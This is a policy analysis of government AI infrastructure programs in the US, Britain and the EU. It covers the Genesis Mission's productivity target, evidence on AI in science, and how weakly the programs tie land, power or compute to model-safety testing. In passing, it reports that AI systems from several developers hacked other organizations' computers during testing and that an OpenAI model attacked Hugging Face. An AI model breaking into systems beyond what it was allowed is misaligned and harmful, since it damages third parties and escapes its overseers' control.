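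The government has committed just over £2 billion, a small amount compared with these sums. If that money could buy the domestic alternative, it would be worth spending even if the chance of a single year's disruption were only 5%. But £2 billion would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's typical cost, far too little to keep a British model at 90% of the frontier for years. The calculation therefore shows that an alternative would be valuable, but doesn't show that Britain can afford one. Bellon and colleagues advise against trying to copy frontier models and favor investing in power, data, skills and a wider range of chip suppliers.

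A country with its own computers can gain a more modest kind of control by running models whose weights are public, since nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. If a foreign supplier cut off its hospitals and ministries, they could keep working with a weaker model. Clifford listed "critical services in times of market disruption" among the reasons for public compute, which he expected to be the smallest part of Britain's supply.

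Even this protection is incomplete, because both Britain and the EU rely on American chips. Existing chips would keep working after an export ban, but neither could easily buy more. A foreign company's data center in Britain gives the government even less control. The government could regulate and tax it, but the owner would decide which models to run and whether to expand. OpenAI, for example, has already paused its British project.

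### Can AI double the productivity of science?

The Energy Department wants Genesis to double research productivity in ten years, which requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Economists have found that research productivity usually falls. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured it as the growth that comes from new ideas divided by the number of researchers, and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year in the United States since the 1930s. Doubling chip density every two years, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

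If that trend continued, research productivity would fall to about 60% of its current level in ten years. To reach 200%, AI would have to make researchers about 3.3 times as productive as they would otherwise be, an extra gain of nearly 13% a year. The comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so a field that adds the same absolute improvement every year counts as declining. The department could choose an easier measure, such as the number of prototypes. In October 2026 it launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the doubling goal, according to *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (Department of Energy, 2026). It would have been better to settle the measure before announcing the target.

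Evidence on what AI has done for scientists so far is encouraging, though hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognize papers that used AI, and checked against experts' labels, found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

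AI probably caused only part of these differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and someone who publishes a lot has more chances to write at least one paper that uses AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This makes it less likely that these factors explain the whole advantage, but the scientists could still have differed in drive or resources.

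Team size gives a more cautious estimate. Papers that used AI had 19% fewer authors on average. If those papers were otherwise equal to the rest, each author produced about 24% more, a valuable gain but far less than double. Most of the reduction was in junior scientists, whose number per team fell by 31%, so a productivity gain now could leave fewer experienced researchers later.

Hao and colleagues also tested whether AI narrows science. They used another model to place papers in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how much of the space samples of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less space than samples of other papers, and the pattern held in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less. The narrowing is small, and fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so it can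 hardly have changed science as a whole yet. It could become important if most research comes to use AI.

The likely cause is the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This is another reason for governments to pay for new datasets, like the RNA database in the Genesis Mission, because they could extend the use of AI to subjects where it is now rare.

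A later study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), found that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations. The results depended on how scientists used AI, and novelty and impact were high where they adapted it creatively to their own field. These findings are compatible with the earlier study, because individual papers can be original even when many of them concentrate on the same few areas. However, both studies rely on publication records, and citations are a poor measure of whether a discovery proved useful.

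An experiment would be more convincing than a comparison of publications, but the one that seemed to exist for a few months is not reliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so its figures are not sound evidence for Genesis or any similar program.

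Official estimates of AI's successes need care too. Clifford's plan says AlphaFold has saved the equivalent of 400 million years of researchers' time. AlphaFold's public database has more than 200 million predicted structures, so the figure amounts to roughly two years for each. Scientists would never have spent two years on most of those proteins, so AlphaFold must have saved far less time than the plan claims, though it is still a major advance.

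### More papers, and solved problems

The Genesis target would be easy to reach if it were measured in papers. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. They grew by about 41% a year, nearly six times the rate Genesis needs. But arXiv's moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and in October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record that month. AI has made papers easier to write, so the number of papers is now a weaker measure of scientific progress than it used to be.

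Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that AI can speed up discovery. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

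These results make the Genesis target seem less far-fetched than it did in November 2025. If AI can settle in days questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, the past decline in research productivity may be a poor guide to the next ten years. They are weaker evidence that public programs are needed, because private laboratories produced most of the results with their own models and computers, without waiting for the Energy Department.

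Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check a proof without the slow physical tests that most other sciences need. The best defense of Genesis is that it concentrates on experiments, instruments, and data from national laboratories, which private AI developers can't easily provide. On that view, private progress in AI makes public laboratories more valuable, because scientists will have many more promising ideas to test. It also reduces the need for the government to build its own frontier models.

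### How the official documents weighed AI risk

Clifford came closest to an explicit comparison of risks. He wrote that underinvesting in AI seemed much riskier than overinvesting, and called the investment an "asymmetric bet". He argued that Britain would still benefit from existing AI and better infrastructure if progress slowed, and that a stake in the technology could help it shape the future if progress continued.

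This comparison omits a third possibility, that progress continues and does serious harm, for example because criminals use AI to make weapons or developers lose control of it. More investment could make that outcome better or worse. Clifford did recommend more money for the AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI), and he argued that having leading companies would give Britain influence over AI's "values, safety and governance". That is a sensible reason for a country that cares about safety to want to be at the frontier. But Britain would gain this influence only if one of its companies reached the frontier or the institute kept its access to foreign models, while any added risk from faster development would come regardless.

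The White House plan assigns officials to study several dangers but does not weigh them against the benefits of moving faster. The Energy Department's Genesis announcement doesn't mention AI risk, and its one reference to safety is about using AI to keep nuclear weapons safe and reliable. The European plan includes trustworthy AI among its aims and relies on the AI Act to deal with dangerous models, so the case for gigafactories could focus on computing power and industry.

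The economic estimates also leave out serious harm. Bellon and colleagues warn that AI may displace workers and widen inequality, but their model has no scenario in which a dangerous system causes large losses. A government that relied on such estimates to set the terms of its support would see how much delay a safety test causes, but would have no figure for the damage the test might prevent.

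## Safety conditions compared

Officials left the cost of serious harm out of their economic estimates and mostly left model safety out of the programs' terms. The table shows the conditions on each program in early December 2026. A condition counts as binding if a recipient can lose its support or break the law by breaching it.

| Program | Model safety | Security | Siting |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House endorsement of Stargate | Absent | Absent | Voluntary: water-saving cooling, local donations |
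| US permits and federal land | Absent | Binding on military bases only | Absent beyond existing law |
| Energy Department sites | Absent | Binding: ownership and foreign-influence rules at Oak Ridge | Binding: new power, utilities, restoring the land |
| US electricity measures | Absent | Absent | Binding: paying up front for grid upgrades; voluntary: the ratepayer pledge |
| Genesis Mission | Absent | Binding: vetting, cybersecurity, export controls | Absent |
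| British growth zones | Absent | Binding for "strategic" data centers | Binding for "strategic" data centers, voluntary for others |
| EU gigafactories | Absent, apart from the AI Act | Binding: ownership, data location, user screening | Binding: power, energy and water efficiency |

Five of the seven programs have some binding security condition and four have binding siting conditions, but none adds a model-safety condition of its own. This is probably because agencies ask for protection against problems they would have to deal with themselves. The Energy Department could be left with an abandoned building on its land, and electricity regulators hear from customers when bills rise. But few people would blame the agency that provided the site if a model trained there later helped someone attack a hospital's computers.

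Only President Biden's order on federal land set all three kinds of condition. Trump revoked it before any developer had built under it.

### Leverage before signing

The Biden administration offered developers land and quick permits in return for model-safety evaluations. The case for setting such conditions early is that a government has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once a developer holds a 20-year lease, adding a condition takes the developer's consent or a new law.

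The White House had little leverage to impose safety conditions on Stargate because it was providing little that it could withhold. Britain has more, since a place in one of its AI growth zones may get a data center power years sooner. A month of testing before each release would be a small burden compared with that benefit.

Tax relief could give a government even more leverage. The tax credit that OpenAI requested in October 2025 could be worth billions of dollars at Abilene alone. Congress could create such a credit and make it conditional on testing, wherever the data center stood. Few companies would give up that much money to avoid a test. However, the credit would go to the owners of the buildings and chips, such as Oracle, so the law would have to require them to include the testing condition in their contracts with OpenAI.

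The second argument for conditions is that the public bears much of the risk. According to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems each hacked other organizations' computers during testing in the summer of 2026. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardized safety tests. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that September found 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

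A model that can break into computers is equally dangerous whether its developer trained it on public or private land, so the risk to the public is a reason to test every frontier model, not only those with government support. That risk justifies a special condition on supported models mainly where the support made the model possible or sped up its development, because the government then helped to create the risk.

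### The CHIPS Act as a precedent

The United States has attached demanding terms to industrial support before. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion to companies building or expanding chip factories in the country. Recipients had to agree not to expand chip production significantly in China and a few other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. If a company broke that promise, the Commerce Department could take back the whole award. Companies also couldn't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and their builders had to pay prevailing wages. The department added its own terms for applicants seeking more than $150 million, including a plan for workers' child care and a share of any unexpectedly high profits.

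The China rule is a security condition, and the wage and child-care terms are siting conditions. None of them required anyone to test what the chips could be used for. The act is still a useful precedent because the China rule governed what a company did far from the subsidized factory, as a model-safety condition would have to. But the China rule was much easier to enforce than a model-safety condition would be, because officials can see whether a company has built a factory in China, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

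The columnist Ezra Klein objected in 2023 that the government was loading too many goals onto projects it wanted finished quickly, which he called "everything-bagel liberalism". Large chip makers accepted the conditions anyway, because the awards ran to billions of dollars each. A company might refuse the same conditions if it were offered only the chance to rent federal land.

Governments can also negotiate away their own conditions. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned most of Intel's unpaid CHIPS money into shares in the company. As part of the deal, it dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

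### Would conditions slow construction?

Trump's main objection to new requirements is that the United States could lose its lead. On May 21, 2026, he postponed signing an order on frontier models because he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in a newsletter by binarybreakaway (2026), *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In September, Vice President JD Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

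The objection is valid for some siting conditions. Biden's rule on hourly clean power, for example, would have made developers build or pay for new power plants. But a model evaluation wouldn't delay construction, because the developer can train the model only after the chips are running.

An evaluation could delay the model's release and let a rival gain some ground, since the performance of leading AI supercomputers has recently grown by about 8% a month. Testers can reduce the delay by working while the developer does its own checks. The delay still matters, but it is small compared with the years that help with power could save.

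### Would developers go elsewhere?

Developers could avoid a condition attached to federal land by building on private land, as nearly all of them already do. If the terms were too strict, the government might get neither the tests nor the rent.

This objection is weaker for support that developers can't easily replace, such as a large tax credit or an early grid connection in Britain. It is weaker still for public computers, whose users often have no alternative, though few of those users train frontier models.

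Another common objection is that officials who manage land don't know enough about AI to regulate models. A lease can require a specialist body to test the models, as Biden's order did, but that body would need enough staff to test every model the leases covered. The Energy Department has more relevant expertise than most landlords because scientists at its weapons laboratories can judge whether a model reveals nuclear secrets.

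### General law as the alternative

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A general law would cover every frontier model and leave developers with no reason to avoid public land. In principle, this is clearly better than a patchwork of lease terms, and the EU has already taken this approach with the AI Act.

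The United States has no such federal law. Trump opposes one, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said rapid advances in AI had made the ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. Members have introduced bills that would require testing before release, but none has passed.

A president could require evaluations in new federal leases without waiting for Congress, which is the main practical advantage of conditions over legislation. Trump is unlikely to do so, since he removed the terms Biden had written. Britain also lacks a general law on frontier models, but its ministers could more easily include testing in the additional criteria they have promised for strategic data centers.

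Liability applies wherever a developer trains its model. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of such claims gives companies a reason to test their models. However, a court can act only after the harm has occurred, and the company may be unable to pay if the damage is very large.

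### Testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AISI

Governments mostly rely on agreements that companies can leave, rather than on binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute that is now CAISI access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require public transparency about the tests.

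CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is about 0.03% of what Abilene cost to build. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

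In October a White House official said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either has while the center publishes nothing.

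Britain's institute has more money but depends just as much on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give it their new models to test, Anthropic for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Both companies kept their memoranda with the British government and began supporting its new biosecurity laboratory in October. Their partnerships with Britain evidently don't depend on letting the institute test each new model.

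### The federal testing policy of 2026

The order that Trump had put off in May became Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It works in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold.
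2. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can strengthen their defenses before others get the model.

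Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered a week would still meet its terms. The order also rules out using the system to create a mandatory license for new models.

The system could identify a dangerous model early, and power companies would benefit from a warning. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the threshold.

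Outsiders can't easily check the system either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already hold defense contracts, have secure facilities, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, which could be a problem if the government has only 30 days.

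By July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order can work wherever the developer trained the model, so it is far more powerful than a lease term. It may also discourage developers from volunteering for tests if they think a bad result could lead to a suspension.

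On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. The text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

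The value of the audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. If each signatory picks its own auditor, the accord won't change that.

At the same White House event, Trump repeated his support for rapid data-center construction and said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". The main developers were there and he was promising them help to build, but he missed a good opportunity to make that help depend on the audits. None of the programs in the table requires a company that receives land, power or public compute to take part in the accord, the NSA's testing system, or an agreement with CAISI or the UK AISI.

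### A model trained on federal land in late 2026

The first data centers at Portsmouth won't open until 2028, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a large American developer leases a finished data center on Energy Department land and trains a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the run takes about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer plans to release the model in the United States, Britain and the EU in December 2026.

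| Possible evaluator | Rule | Must it evaluate the model before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, as landlord | The lease, if its terms resemble Oak Ridge's | No |
| CAISI | Its agreement with the developer, if there is one | No; either side can decline |
| NSA and other agencies | Order 14409 | No; the developer decides whether to offer access |
| External auditor | September 2026 accord | No legal duty, and only if the developer signed |
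| UK AISI | Memorandum with the British government, if there is one | No |
| The developer | California's frontier AI law | Yes, under a safety framework it writes itself |
| The developer | EU AI Act | Yes, for release in the EU |

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a model. Developers don't have to allow outside testing, but they must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. If the training run had lasted 25 days, it would have stayed below California's threshold but been well above the AI Act's.

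New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The developer must evaluate its own model, but nobody else is required to evaluate it. The same would be true if the developer had trained the model at Abilene or any other private site. Biden's order would have added government evaluations, but no power to block the release.

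### Public money and compute for safety research

Governments could also support safety by funding research on it, but the sums are small, and none of the programs appears to reserve a fixed share of its computers for safety research.

| Public support | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, annual budget | $10 million | 3.4% of the first large Genesis call |
| UK AISI, extra money for testing in the October 2026 Budget | £120 million | 6% of Britain's £2 billion for public compute |
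| UK AISI's Alignment Project, at its launch in July 2025 | £15 million | 0.75% of the same £2 billion |

The percentages show only scale, since this money is separate from the programs beside it. The Alignment Project funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control, and its £15 million included contributions from partners. The other two amounts pay mostly for testing, which finds problems but doesn't necessarily solve them.

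Other programs allow for safety research without setting an amount for it. The US pilot of public AI computing included it in its research priorities. Trump's June order told the budget office to check whether existing grants could go to people who develop AI tools for finding software flaws. The EU's RAISE has a strand for research on AI itself, which can include safety but doesn't have to.

Reserving a small share of a large private site could provide much more. One percent of Abilene's capacity is about 10,200 H100-equivalents, nearly twice that of Britain's Isambard-AI. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would be worth about $179 million a year, or 18 times CAISI's budget. A government that wanted this capacity in return for its support would have to offer the developer something worth more. It would also have to negotiate access to the developer's unreleased models, since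 many safety experiments can't be done with chips alone.
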